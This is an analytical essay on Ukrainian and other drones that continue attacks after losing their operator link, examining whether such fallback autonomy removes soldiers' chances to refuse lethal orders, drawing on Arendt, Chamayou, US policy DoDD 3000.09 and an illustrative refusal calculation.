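# Weapons that strike without a live link, and the operators who might have refused

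## The argument and the terms it uses

A military drone is an aircraft, boat or ground vehicle with no crew on board. Many armed drones still have a pilot, who watches the drone's video from somewhere else and sends commands back. If the pilot refuses to strike, the drone does not attack. Russian jamming often cuts the connection to the pilot, so Ukrainian forces now also fly drones that can finish an attack alone when that happens.

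Weapons that strike without a live link are easy to understand as an answer to jamming, but they may also matter politically. Governments have always needed people to kill for them, and some of those people have refused. A weapon that can finish an attack without its pilot may remove one of the points at which a person could have refused, and a ruler who worries about disobedience might count that as a benefit.

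### One sortie

On a sortie of the kind Ukrainian crews fly, a pilot has orders to strike a truck. The *link* is the radio, cable or satellite connection that carries video to him and commands back to the drone. He is the *operator*, meaning anyone who steers or supervises a weapon after launch and can confirm or stop a strike. He finds a truck on the screen, decides that it is the right one and marks it for the drone's guidance software. *Target confirmation* is this decision to attack a particular object or person. The drone dives, and the video cuts out a few seconds before impact.

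Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who is now an analyst for a Ukrainian drone regiment, says in El HuffPost's *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen solos hasta el objetivo* (August 2026) that crews often lose the signal shortly before impact. Many Ukrainian drones therefore have a "target lock", which keeps them on the marked target after the pilot loses the connection. Jamming can cause the loss, but a steep dive can also break a satellite connection, according to UNIAN's *Українські БпЛА навчилися вражати ціль, навіть коли РФ глушить зв'язок з оператором*, which draws on the same interview.

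If a child then runs out from behind the truck, an operator with a working link can send an *abort*, a command that stops an attack already under way. The geographer Derek Gregory, in Geographical Imaginations' *Theory of the drone 12*, quotes an American sensor operator, the crew member who holds a laser on the target to guide the missile. His crew picks a second site in advance, perhaps an empty field a few hundred feet away. If children wander into view, he calls "abort" and moves the laser to that site, so that the missile explodes away from people. Gregory also gives the grimmer account of Brandon Bryant, another American operator, who had about eight seconds in which he could still divert a missile. With seven left, he saw no one on the ground. Then, very late, a child walked around the corner of the building. An abort therefore needs a picture, a channel for the command and enough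 time to use both, and when a link fails, the picture and the channel are usually lost together.

*Lost link* is the state of a weapon whose link has failed because of jamming, a fault or someone on its own side switching it off. The weapon's design determines what it does next. Under *fallback autonomy*, it continues the attack by itself. Under a *fail-safe default*, it returns, lands, waits or disarms instead of striking. In the sortie with the truck, a drone with fallback autonomy hits the truck whether or not a child is there, unless its software can recognise a reason to stop.

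Fallback autonomy is narrower than what most people mean by a killer robot. An *autonomous weapon system* can select and attack targets without further human action once someone has activated it. *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) reports an apparent case, in which Ukrainian investigators found object-recognition software in the wreckage. The software is better evidence of what the drone could do than of what it did. If the report is right, nobody confirmed the target. Zhluktenko, speaking in the same month, says that every system now in the field keeps a person substantially involved, above all in choosing the target. Both statements can be true only if he means Ukrainian systems.

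Many cases fall in between. An expert interviewed for UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* describes an operator guiding a drone to the right area, where it searches for and identifies the target on its own if contact fails. Ukraine gave a similar account of Operation Spiderweb, its June 2025 attack on Russian air bases. As UNIAN relates it, some drones that had lost their signal kept to a planned route, and their warheads armed themselves when the drones detected a target. In these cases, a person chooses the place and the kind of target, and the machine selects which object to hit. The term "fallback autonomy" covers these cases as well as the locked-on truck, though the operator decides much more in the case of the truck.

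*Refusal* is a decision by someone in the chain of command not to carry out an order to use lethal force, whether openly or through quiet inaction. An operator who aborts a strike because he thinks the people in the truck should live is refusing, and so is one who pretends he can't find the truck. An operator who aborts because a child has appeared is usually doing what his rules require, which isn't refusal. All three need a live link to the weapon. *Defection* means that soldiers or police refuse as a group or go over to the government's opponents.

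### The ruler who needs helpers

The idea that machines might free a ruler from needing other people's consent is much older than any of these weapons. Its best-known statement is a sentence by the political theorist Hannah Arendt, which makes sense only in the context of the argument around it.

In *On Violence*, Arendt (1969) distinguishes power from violence, which people tend to confuse. Power, in her sense, is the ability of people to act in concert, so it belongs to a group and lasts only while the group stays together. Violence relies on implements and can, up to a point, be carried out without many people. Governments use both, but she holds that power comes first, since somebody has to carry out the violence. Even a tyrant who rules against everyone "needs helpers in the business of violence", though perhaps not very many.

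Arendt's evidence comes from revolutions. She argues that governments have always outgunned their subjects so heavily that better weapons hardly alter the odds, in answer to theorists who had been saying for decades that modern weapons made revolt hopeless. The advantage lasts only as long as soldiers and police are willing to use their weapons. When they no longer are, the uprising continues and the weapons change hands, as they did within a few hours in the Hungarian revolution. She argues similarly that slave masters, who were always outnumbered by their slaves, kept control more through solidarity with one another than through superior means of coercion.

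She then allows one exception. Robot soldiers would remove the human factor altogether and could conceivably "permit one man with a push button to destroy whomever he pleased". She hedges this and says no more about it there. It also seems at odds with her claim, two pages before, that technical improvements make hardly any difference. Presumably robots are different because they replace the helpers, whereas tanks only equip them. People were discussing robots at the time. Arendt (1969), in *Reflections on Violence*, an earlier version of the essay, repeats a badly mistaken forecast that they would make human soldiers obsolete "within a very few years".

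An obvious reply is that somebody must still build the robots. Roger Berkowitz addresses it in the Hannah Arendt Center's *The Impact of Modern Warfare on Power and Politics* (2013), where he applies Arendt's sentence to drones. He grants that no tyrant is fully autonomous. But programming and maintaining machines are different jobs from arresting and killing dissenters, and he thinks a programmer or an electrician can justify his work to himself far more easily than a secret agent can. Berkowitz's *Artificial Intelligence and Total Domination* (2022) discusses the same sentence in relation to artificial intelligence and authoritarian governments.

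The plainest political version of the idea came from the campaign against autonomous weapons. In November 2012 Tom Malinowski, then Washington director of the advocacy organisation Human Rights Watch, published an article on military robots. His concern was full autonomy. He wrote that drones do not radically change how people wage war so long as a human being decides whether to fire. He conceded that armies can train people to commit terrible crimes, but argued that most people have limits, which he traced to morality, empathy, revulsion, loyalty to their community and fear of punishment. Tyrants therefore cannot always count on their troops, and he listed several who had found this out, from the Soviet coup plotters of 1991 to Hosni Mubarak. He then asked readers to imagine Syria's Bashar al-Assad with drones programmed to hunt protest leaders, or to fire on any gathering of more than five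 people. Such a ruler would have an army that never refuses an order. Malinowski wanted a treaty to ban fully autonomous weapons before they spread.

The French philosopher Grégoire Chamayou (2019) develops this idea at greatest length in *Teoría del dron*, the Spanish edition of a book published in French in 2013 and in English as *A Theory of the Drone*. Its last chapter, "The factory of political automata", opens with Arendt's sentence and argues against Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist. Arkin holds that armed robots could behave better than soldiers, since they feel no fear, rage or desire for revenge and engineers can build the laws of war into their software. Chamayou replies that Arkin's list of human failings leaves out one, the capacity to disobey. He dreads robots that will never rebel, rather than the rebellious ones that films have taught people to fear.

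He illustrates this with a story from the Paris rising of July 1830. The Duke of Angoulême orders the National Guard to fire on the insurgents, and it refuses. He orders the regular troops to fire on the Guard, and they refuse too. He then orders someone to fire on the troops, but no one is left to do it. For Chamayou, the chief limit on armed violence, apart from the law, is only the conscience of the people who hold the weapons.

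Arkin anticipated the objection, saying in an interview that a robot should be able to reject an order that breaches its ethical rules. Chamayou answers in an endnote that soldiers who refuse to shoot insurgents are seldom enforcing the laws of war. They break with the government because of what the order means politically, which no set of rules in software covers. A conscript may refuse to carry out an order against his neighbours even if it is lawful in form.

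Chamayou also argues that junior people are losing control to their superiors, rather than "man" to "the machine" as is usually said. He borrows the case of a four-star general who watched a drone's video from his office for hours, then telephoned to order the strike himself and chose the type of bomb. Automation would take this further, because whoever sets a value in the software, such as how many civilian deaths are acceptable, decides every later strike with that one choice. Armies use a modest version of this called *predelegation*, in which a superior gives authority to use force in advance in case nobody can reach him. An operator who marks a truck and then loses his link has done something like it on a very small scale.

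Reviewers criticized the book harshly, partly for reasons that matter here. Jeangène Vilmer (2014), in *An Ideology of the Drone*, objects that the book's real subject is the American policy of targeted killing, which a state could pursue with other weapons. He also notes that running four Reaper drones takes about 160 people on the ground. A reviewer in *Society and Space* complains that Chamayou looks only at the small crew flying the aircraft and ignores more than 190 others who work with it. If so many people contribute to a strike, the pilot is not the only one who could refuse.

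### Five premises

Arendt, Malinowski and Chamayou are all writing about machines that need no soldier at all. None of the three discusses a drone whose operator is present, confirms the target and then drops out for the last part of the attack. Applying their argument to that drone is an inference, and it goes through only if all of the following hold:

1. Operators sometimes refuse to strike.
2. Fallback autonomy removes their chance to refuse once the link is lost.
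3. No later chance to refuse, and no equal one elsewhere in the chain of command, remains.
4. Rulers who fear refusal gain by this.
5. The gain carries over to force used at home.

Each of these can fail independently of the others, and the following sections test them in turn. Operators might refuse so rarely that their presence matters little. They might refuse early, by never confirming the target, in which case a drone that only follows a confirmed target takes little away from them. A commander or a launch crew might still be able to stop the attack. A ruler might end up depending on engineers instead of soldiers, and trust the engineers less. And a weapon built to get through jamming at the front may have no particular advantage against a crowd in the capital, where the government is more likely to be doing the jamming.

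The first three premises could also be true even if the last two are false. Fallback autonomy would then be of no particular use to dictators, but the people near the truck would still lose any protection that an operator's second thoughts might have given them.

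## What a weapon does when it loses its operator

Radio links often fail in war, which gives armies a good reason to build weapons that can finish an attack alone, even if every pilot obeys orders. One cause is jamming, in which the enemy broadcasts strong radio energy on a drone's frequencies and drowns out the signals between the drone and its pilot. *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, which the Washington research institute CSIS based on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and drone makers, describes two Russian methods. Portable jammers cover a radius of 200 to 300 metres around something valuable, so the pilot loses contact with the drone as it closes in. Larger equipment disrupts links over much wider areas. Colonel Vadym Sukharevskyi, then the commander of Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces, said that Ukraine's own jammers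 also frequently interfere with Ukrainian drones in the same airspace.

Links also fail without jamming. A hill or a building can block the signal, and the risk grows as the drone flies further away or drops towards its target. Relay equipment can carry the signal past an obstacle, but crews do not always have it. Even a working link may deliver the picture two or three seconds late, so a moving truck is no longer where the operator sees it.

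Armies that had not faced good jammers were slow to see the problem. Skydio, an American company, designed its X2 drone around US military requirements from the early 2010s, when the expected battlefields were like Iraq and Afghanistan. The drone's radio used fixed frequencies. The company told CSIS that Russian jamming in 2022 caused communication failures and damaged its reputation with Ukrainian forces.

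The gain from letting software fly the last stretch appears to be large. Ukrainian operators told CSIS that small, cheap drones usually succeed 10 to 15 percent of the time, and that highly skilled pilots manage 30 to 50 percent. CSIS estimates that the software raises the rate to 70 to 80 percent, so one or two drones can do what used to take eight or nine. These estimates come from interviews, and some of the people who vouched for them work for companies in the industry. A strike also counts as a success if the drone lands within a reasonable distance of the target, which may leave a tank damaged but not destroyed. But even if the true gain were half as big, an army short of soldiers would want it. Part of the gain comes from making up for poor piloting, and CSIS reports that soldiers can learn to use the software in a day or less.

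### Six responses to a lost link

A weapon that has lost its link can respond in six main ways, and some designs combine several of them.

| Response | Does it strike without a link? | Who chooses the individual target? |
|---|---|---|
| Return or land | No | Nobody |
| Wait for the link | No | The operator, if contact returns |
| Disarm | No | Nobody |
| Finish an attack on a confirmed target | Yes | The operator, during the flight |
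| Fly to a fixed target | Yes | Planners or the operator, before launch |
| Search an area | Yes | The software |

In the last row, no person chooses the individual target. In every row above it, either a person has chosen what the weapon hits or the weapon does not deliberately hit anything.

Returning, landing, waiting and disarming are all fail-safe defaults. A drone that returns gives up the mission but survives to fly again. This suits a reconnaissance drone better than a cheap explosive one that its crew may not want back. A drone that lands comes down wherever it is, quite possibly among the enemy.

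Matthew Corbett, an American lieutenant colonel writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, imagines a drone that goes back for instructions when jamming cuts its link. It first searches areas that its unit chose before launch, looking for items on a list of enemy equipment. It then flies towards the place where it lost contact, and on towards its operator, until it can report what it has found. Artillery may well fire on the target, but a person hears about it first. Corbett writes that no single military drone yet has all the abilities this would require.

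A drone can also keep flying forwards until its link returns. The VGI-9, which manufacturers described to CSIS as one of the most widely used targeting systems in Ukraine, has a cruise control. A pilot who runs into interference can set the drone to hold its height, speed and direction until it comes out on the other side, where he looks for a target as usual. CSIS calls this a "fail-safe", meaning that the drone does not crash. This report uses the term for a default that protects the people below the drone, and cruise control also fits that definition if the drone doesn't attack anything on the way.

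Disarming would make the warhead harmless once the link failed. This should be possible in principle, because designers already make lethal functions depend on conditions. The VGI-9's targeting does not work until the crew enters a code, so that an enemy who captures the drone cannot use it. A designer could make a warhead depend on a live link in much the same way, but anyone with a jammer could then defeat the weapon. Returning, landing and waiting have the same drawback, which is probably the main reason an army under heavy jamming would prefer something else.

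### Finishing what a person started

Ukraine has widely adopted weapons that finish an attack on a confirmed target. Its soldiers call the technique last-mile navigation, which CSIS defines as taking over once the drone can see the target and the operator has confirmed it. When the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law demonstrated it to CSIS, the pilot found a moving truck on the screen and flipped a switch. A red square appeared around the truck, and the software began to fly the drone. According to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, such drones memorise an image of the target and can stay locked onto it as it moves. Russia and Ukraine have both put growing effort into these drones since at least mid-2023.

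The pilot may keep some influence after the switch. With the VGI-9, he can still make small corrections until the link fails, after which he can no longer intervene.

How long the pilot waits depends on how far away the drone was when it locked on. CSIS reports that the distance at which software can recognise a target has grown from 300 metres to about a kilometre in combat, and to two kilometres in the best conditions. At 100 kilometres an hour, a drone covers 300 metres in about 11 seconds, one kilometre in 36 seconds and two kilometres in 72. A longer range lets the pilot confirm a target from outside the jammers' reach, but he may have to confirm it sooner, and there may be more time in which nobody can stop the attack.

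Confirming a target can also involve less human judgment than the term suggests. CSIS writes in the same report that last-stretch guidance takes over after either the operator or recognition software has identified the target. One Ukrainian kit, ZIR, detects and locks onto targets on its own from a kilometre away. CSIS also insists that people still decide whether to attack, and both statements can be true if the software proposes a target and the operator approves it. But the software would fly the last kilometre the same way without that approval.

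With a fixed target, people make the choice before launch. Operation Spiderweb, the attack on Russian air bases, is probably the clearest case. Janes, a defence publisher, quotes Ukraine's security service, the SBU, as saying that the drones that flew on without a signal attacked "a specifically designated target". Vasyl Maliuk, the head of the SBU, said in remarks reported by UNN that each operator was assigned a specific aircraft. UNIAN's account of the operation did not rule out that the software picked the planes, but the software did not pick them if the drones that lost contact kept to their assigned aircraft.

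It is less clear how many planes the drones hit without a pilot. Chatham House's *Ukraine's Operation Spider's Web is a game-changer for modern drone warfare* (2025) describes pilots losing the signal only temporarily, with autopilot software keeping the drones on their paths while it was gone. Janes thinks operators probably took manual control when the drones arrived. The claim that drones completed strikes on their own comes from the service that ran the attack, which had good reason to make it sound impressive.

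Ukraine's long-range drones also follow routes that people plan in advance. CSIS spoke to an operator of the Lyutyi, a drone reportedly responsible for as many as four in five of the successful strikes on Russian refineries. He receives a document of 15 to 20 pages on the target and the plan, written by people he does not know. At the time of those interviews, a person still flew most of the final approach, and officials declined to explain how the drone stayed connected to its operator. A refinery will still be there when the drone arrives, but an aircraft may have left or may have mechanics working on it. People deciding on a strike before launch cannot account for that.

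### Weapons that search

With a weapon that searches an area, a person chooses the area and usually the kind of target, and software chooses the specific target. Such a weapon is an autonomous weapon system while its link is down, even if its makers call it something else. The evidence that anyone has used one to kill is weaker than the headlines suggest.

The best-known case comes from Libya, where in 2020 the UN-recognised government, with Turkish help, drove back the forces of General Khalifa Haftar. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021), which was investigating breaches of an arms embargo, wrote that drones had hunted down Haftar's supply convoys and retreating troops. It gave the Kargu-2, an attack drone made by the Turkish state-owned company STM, as an example of autonomous weapons "programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with an operator. News outlets around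 the world soon ran headlines saying that a drone had attacked soldiers without human control.

The panel's own wording is more careful, or perhaps just vaguer. It wrote that the convoys came under attack from uncrewed combat aircraft "or" from autonomous weapons such as the Kargu-2, and did not say which had hit what. Its sentence about programming describes what the weapons could do without a link, but no occasion on which one did so. The panel also reported significant casualties among Haftar's air-defence units, which it attributed to the two kinds of weapon in combination. Connecticut Public (2021) and Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) both point out that the panel never says explicitly that an autonomous weapon killed anyone. Zachary Kallenborn, one of the two writers who first drew attention to the passage, began his own assessment with "If anyone was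 killed".

STM's chief executive, Ozgur Guleryuz, denied the story altogether. According to EurAsian Times, he said that a human operator has to press a button before the drone attacks. But UNIDIR's *Libya’s UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons* notes that the company had also claimed the Kargu-2 could tell targets apart by features as subtle as a face. Manufacturers have a motive to exaggerate a drone's abilities when selling it and to play them down when the United Nations is asking about it.

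UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, concludes that it is impossible to say whether the attack counts as autonomous warfare. If the drones found and chose their own targets, it probably does. If they only locked onto something and followed it, they were closer to heat-seeking missiles, which have existed for decades. People on the ground could not have told the difference, because an autonomous drone looks like any other. The panel's report is therefore some evidence that a weapon able to attack without a link reached a battlefield, but very poor evidence that it killed anybody without one.

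New Scientist published a more specific claim on 10 June 2026. According to the Oxford Internet Institute's summary, *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026), a senior figure in Ukraine's defence industry described a test, two years earlier, of drones set to destroy anything in a given area. AVbrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* identifies him as Alexander Kokhanovskyy, the owner of a drone company. He told New Scientist that his drones had flown to the front in "Terminator Mode", with no video or other connection, and had killed Russian soldiers. "Everything it sees will be killed," he said. If that is literally true, people chose the area but did not specify even the kind of target.

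Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) adds that the test involved ten drones near the town of Chasiv Yar around mid-2024, and that the drones cut their own communications link before searching. Kokhanovskyy's words suggest that they may never have had one. In both accounts, the drones searched without a link because Ukrainians had decided they should, not because of Russian jamming.

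Kokhanovskyy is the only source for this account. He makes drones, so the attention may be good for business, and AVbrief reports that his company has not repeated the trial. The drones sent back no video, so anyone who counted the dead must have done so another way. Kyiv has not confirmed the test, and its official position is that it fields no such systems. That position makes his account slightly more credible, because a man inventing a sales pitch might have picked one that embarrassed his government less. Gerald Mako also writes in Small Wars Journal that Ukraine prohibits the use of artificial intelligence in the final stage of interception. This can't be right as it stands, because Ukraine openly buys last-stretch guidance.

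Teslova (2026), in *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines*, relays what experts told the BBC about the Hornet, a Ukrainian drone that strikes supply vehicles far behind the front. Nick Brown, a weapons expert at Janes, said Ukraine can launch hundreds of them towards "a rough target area over 100 miles away" and use artificial intelligence to direct them onto Russian military targets as they find them. Developers trained the software on thousands of hours of footage of Russian equipment. Brown's description leaves no obvious moment for an operator to approve each target, though it doesn't rule one out. If operators don't approve each target, search weapons have already gone from a single unconfirmed test to regular use. That would be hard to reconcile with Zhluktenko's statement, three months later, that a person is still substantially involved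 in every system in the field.

### How common they are

Drones of all kinds now do most of the killing in Ukraine. *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes* (Thomas, 2026) attributes the figure in its title to Mykhailo Fedorov, the former defence minister. But that figure is weak evidence of autonomy. In December 2024, Ukrainian forces attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi with dozens of drones and ground robots and no infantry, and CSIS found that people had steered the machines remotely throughout.

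Drones with artificial intelligence on board were rare at that time. In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 of them, about half a percent of its nearly two million drones of all types. Their share has certainly risen since. Trench Art, a military news site, dates the large-scale use of artificial intelligence for targeting to 2025 on short-range explosive drones and to 2026 on fixed-wing drones that fly further. Even so, *The Ukrainian Defense Technology Market*, published in March 2026 by KSE Institute, a research institute in Kyiv, describes artificial intelligence in this field as still mainly "human-in-the-loop", meaning a person remains part of the decision.

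Nobody can work out from these figures how many strikes happen without a link, because a drone with last-stretch guidance may keep its connection all the way to the target, and its pilot may never need the software. The success rate of 70 to 80 percent dates from about 2024, before both sides had fully adapted, and applies to targets that somebody had already confirmed.

How well weapons perform when they search alone is much less certain. An expert interviewed by UNN says artificial intelligence helps select and recognise targets in practically every video Ukrainian units release of long-range strikes on Russian supply lines. Armies seldom publish videos of their mistakes, so the footage doesn't show how often these weapons fail. The article also warns that a drone flying 200 kilometres on its own could make an error on the way and endanger civilians or its own side. UNIDIR expected the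 drones in Libya to fail constantly in such a complicated environment, and thought the first users of such weapons would be those who cared least about the consequences.

### Who decides, and when

Several people help decide what a weapon does when its link fails. Designers decide what the software can do. Commanders and crews then choose within those limits, usually before launch. Corbett's imaginary drone, for example, falls back on tasks that its unit loaded in advance. A pilot who switches on cruise control or locks onto a truck chooses later, sometimes only seconds before he loses contact.

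The designers' limits can also change after an army buys the weapon. Mako observes that armed forces write their rules for a piece of equipment and then expect it to stay much the same, but a software update a week later could greatly expand what it does. With the right sensors and computing power, a drone that used to turn back when it lost its link could start to search instead, without looking any different from outside. This is one reason legal limits on lost-link responses are hard to check.

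Some designers want weapons to operate without the link even when nobody is jamming it. The Fourth Law told CSIS that it hopes pilots will eventually only have to launch a drone and mark a point on a map. The drone would fly there, drop its bomb and return in radio silence. This would help protect crews, whose radio transmissions can reveal where they are hiding. But autonomy meant as a fallback would become the normal way of flying, and the owner of a weapon that can finish its mission without an operator could exclude the operator by switching off the radio.

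An army can beat jamming and keep the operator by using a cable instead of radio. Some drones in Ukraine trail a thin optical fibre back to the pilot, so there is no radio link to jam. The pilot can still see the video and call off the attack. But the drone cannot fly further than the fibre reaches, and a snag or a break would cut the link. A cable would be of little use to a Hornet 100 miles from its crew. At shorter ranges, though, armies do have a choice, and they have used fibre often enough that Corbett mentions recent pictures of treetops littered with it.

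## Which human decisions are removed and which remain

Several people have usually had a chance to stop a strike before the drone loses its link. An officer approved it, someone planned the route and chose the target or the area, someone else may have fitted the warhead, and a crew launched the drone. The operator comes last and may get two chances to stop it, one when he confirms the target and one afterwards, when he can still abort.

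### Six chances to refuse

Fallback autonomy does not remove all of these chances, and the number it removes depends on the design. The table covers the case where a drone locked onto a confirmed target loses its link after the operator marks the target, and the other two kinds lose it before the operator sees anything.

| Chance to refuse | What the person may know | Confirmed target | Fixed target | Area search |
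|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approving the strike | Its purpose and the intelligence behind it | Remains | Remains | Remains |
| Planning it | The target or area in detail | Remains | Remains | Remains |
| Loading the weapon | Perhaps only that someone will use it | Remains | Remains | Remains |
| Launching it | The order, and perhaps the target | Remains | Remains | Remains |
| Confirming the target | What the camera shows | Remains | Removed | Removed |
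| Aborting | What the camera shows, until impact | Removed | Removed | Removed |

Without a live link, everyone who acts before launch can still refuse, but the operator can no longer abort the strike, whatever the weapon's design. If the weapon is sent to a fixed target, the operator also loses the chance to check again a target that people have already chosen. If it searches an area for targets, nobody sees the particular object or person before it strikes.

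American policy makes almost the same distinction. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) calls a weapon semi-autonomous if it is meant to attack only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks is such a group, but a model of tank is not. Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the original 2012 version, considers this the most significant clarification in the document in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*. By this test, a pilot who marks a truck has selected it even if he then loses contact, but a pilot who sends a drone to look for trucks has not selected any.

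*Military and killer robots*, by the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, argues that an autonomous weapon breaks the chain from the commander who orders force to the person who pulls the trigger, and that the operator no longer determines where, when or against what the weapon applies force. This is a fair description of a drone searching an area, but it fits the locked-on truck much less well, because there the operator has chosen the target and fixed the time of the strike to within a few seconds and the place, usually, to within a few hundred metres.

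The six chances to refuse may not belong to six different people. In a small crew, one soldier may plan, load, launch and steer, and if he has no objection beforehand, he probably won't have one at the controls. Larger operations divide the work among more people, but each of them knows less. Most of the support staff whom Chamayou's critics counted maintain aircraft and equipment, and probably never learn of a particular strike in time to stop it.

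A person standing next to a weapon can also stop it without any link. Until 2023, American policy allowed certain defensive weapons to choose targets under supervision only if people were present at the site. Scharre explains that those people could shut down a malfunctioning weapon by hand. The 2023 version dropped the requirement. The requirement could never have helped with a drone in the air, which the operator has no other way to reach once the link is gone.

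### What doing nothing means

Under a fail-safe default, an operator can refuse by doing nothing. The drone does not attack if he hesitates, says he can't find the target, or stops answering. Under fallback autonomy, the drone attacks unless someone stops it, which nobody can do after the link fails.

With a locked-on target, this reversal happens in two steps. Once the pilot flips the switch, the drone will continue its attack unless he intervenes, even if the link is working perfectly. If the link then fails, he can no longer intervene. With a fixed target or an area search, both steps happen at once. If an operator is still undecided when he loses the ability to intervene, the attack continues as if he had approved it.

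Doing nothing is the easiest way to refuse. An abort is a definite act that a superior can ask about afterwards, whereas a soldier who never found the target has a much better excuse. Under a fail-safe default, jamming strengthens that excuse, because a commander who sees a drone come home may be unable to tell whether the enemy or his own pilot ended the mission. Fallback autonomy removes most of that cover, because jamming no longer explains why a drone did not strike.

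Under the American directive, an operator's silence can either stop an attack or let it continue. If a weapon cannot complete an attack within the time, area and other limits that its commanders intended, it must end the attack or get more input from the operator, so it stops if the operator is silent. Within those limits, an "operator-supervised" autonomous weapon only has to let operators step in, and it can continue if they do nothing. The U.S. Department of Defense lists jamming and degraded communications among the causes of failure, but adds that minimising failure does not mean reducing risk as far as possible by never attacking anything.

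Silence is also poor evidence of what an operator thinks. Stop Killer Robots doubts that people supervising autonomous weapons could follow events well enough to intervene, because there would be more data than a human can review. An operator who says nothing may agree with the strike, but he may also be watching a different drone or not understand what the software is about to do. When the weapon requires his approval, confusion prevents strikes, including ones he would have wanted, but when it requires only his silence, confusion lets through strikes he would have stopped.

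### An illustrative calculation

A calculation with invented figures can show how much the operator adds to the chance that someone refuses, though real operators may refuse far less often. Suppose an order to strike passes through three people before launch, each of whom refuses 2 percent of the time. The operator who sees the target refuses 10 percent of the time. For now, assume that no one's decision affects anyone else's and that every drone that attacks hits its target.

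With a live link, all four obey the order in 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.90 = 84.7 percent of cases, so at least one refuses in 15.3 percent. If the link always fails before the operator sees the target, and the drone attacks anyway, only the first three can refuse, and at least one of them does in 5.9 percent of cases.

Links do not always fail. If only 60 percent of sorties lose theirs, the rounded results for 100 orders are as follows.

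| Result | Link always works | 60% lose link, fallback autonomy | 60% lose link, fail-safe default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone refuses before launch | 5.9 | 5.9 | 5.9 |
| The operator refuses | 9.4 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| The lost link prevents the strike | 0 | 0 | 56.5 |
| The strike goes ahead | 84.7 | 90.4 | 33.9 |

Fallback autonomy completes 90.4 percent of the strikes, and a fail-safe default completes 33.9 percent. Nearly all of that gap is due to jamming. Of the 56.5 extra strikes per 100, an operator with a working link would have refused fewer than six. An army's decision to buy fallback autonomy is therefore very weak evidence about whether it fears refusal, although the people hit by those few strikes would have been better off with an operator watching.

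The last column also shows how well jamming can hide a refusal. Under the fail-safe default, about 60 of every 100 orders result in a launch but no strike, and the operator's refusal accounts for only one in sixteen of those.

The calculation overstates how much refusal is lost with drones that lock onto a confirmed target, because their operators have already had one chance to refuse. Suppose the operator's 10 percent chance of refusing is made up of 8 points for refusing to confirm the target and 2 for aborting later. If the link always fails after confirmation, someone still refuses in 13.4 percent of cases, compared with 15.3 percent over a live link. The operator therefore keeps most of their influence, provided that most refusals come early.

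Small chances of refusal add up over a campaign of many strikes. If an operator has a 10 percent chance of refusing each strike, the chance of at least one refusal in 20 strikes with a live link is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88 percent. If each drone has a 60 percent chance of losing its link and attacking anyway, that falls to 56 percent. Even when every link holds, the expected number of refusals is only two, so about 18 of the 20 strikes still happen.

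That figure also depends heavily on refusals being independent of each other. Suppose that one operator in ten refuses every such order, the other nine never refuse, and a single operator flies all 20 missions. Each strike still has a 10 percent chance of being refused, but the chance of at least one refusal in the series is also only 10 percent. If the operator does refuse, all 20 strikes fail. A government would find independent refusals a nuisance, but an operator who refuses every order could stop an entire operation. Refusals among operators who know one another and talk about their orders would probably fall somewhere between these two patterns.

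People at different points in the chain of command may also refuse the same orders. If the operator only objects to orders the launch crew would already have rejected, removing him changes nothing. His refusal matters most when he objects to something no one else could have seen.

A commander may also replace an operator who refuses. If a second operator has the same 10 percent chance of refusing, both will refuse only 1 percent of the time, and with a third operator, all three will refuse only 0.1 percent of the time. If the target is a building, the first refusal may only delay the strike briefly, but a truck may have driven away by then. When an operator aborts in the last few seconds, the commander has no time to find a replacement before the drone would have hit. This is probably the rarest kind of refusal but the hardest to overrule, and every form of fallback autonomy removes it.

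### The latest chance and the only chance

The claim that fallback autonomy removes "the last point" at which a human could refuse is true whenever the link fails if "last" means the latest in time, but false if it means the only one left. The launch crew can still refuse, as can everyone before them. When the operator can no longer intervene, someone earlier in the process becomes the last person able to stop the strike.

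Harold Hering, who trained as an American nuclear missile officer in 1973, describes the job on Radiolab (2017). Launch officers waited in an underground bunker for an order to turn their keys. He was taught that each officer directly controlled more firepower than all the generals in all the wars in history. Nobody could recall a missile after launch, so an officer with doubts had to act on them before turning his key.

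When the army relies on an earlier person, it loses whatever the operator would have learned between launch and impact. Sometimes that is nothing important. A crew ordered to send drones against a crowd of protesters knows at launch what is wrong with the order, and a soldier can object to it without seeing the crowd on a screen. But a launch crew cannot know that a child will run out from behind the truck. In that case, the army loses a precaution against harming bystanders rather than a soldier's refusal of the order.

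The argument works best for cases in between. An operator is told that a truck carries fighters, but the picture shows a family climbing into it. He reports this, and his superior orders him to strike anyway. An operator needs a live picture to know there is a reason to refuse and a live link to act on it. The launch crew would have sent the drone in good faith. Fallback autonomy therefore removes the final chance to refuse an order like this, which is also the only chance.

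Over time, the lack of a live link can also weaken the earlier chances to refuse. According to Small Wars Journal, weapons that use little or no data link may leave few operator logs or video feeds. That makes it hard to establish afterwards whether an attack was lawful. It would also give a launch crew less reason to object to later strikes, since they might never find out what they had hit in earlier ones.

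### Weapons nobody could call back

One objection is that armies have always used weapons that no one can stop after release. A gunner cannot recall a shell, and a soldier who buries a mine cannot choose who steps on it. Many cruise missiles fly for a long time towards targets that planners chose before launch. The objection has some force, because if none of these weapons made refusal impossible, it is not obvious why a drone that loses its link for ten seconds should.

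The strength of this argument depends on how long the weapon is beyond recall and on whether anyone has chosen the target. A shell is usually in the air for a minute or so at most, and the gun crew has been told where it will land. A drone that locks on from close range is on its own for seconds and follows a target its pilot has seen, so it compares well with the shell on both counts. A drone flying to a fixed target resembles a cruise missile. It may be out of contact for much longer, long enough for an aircraft to leave or workers to arrive, but people did decide what it should hit.

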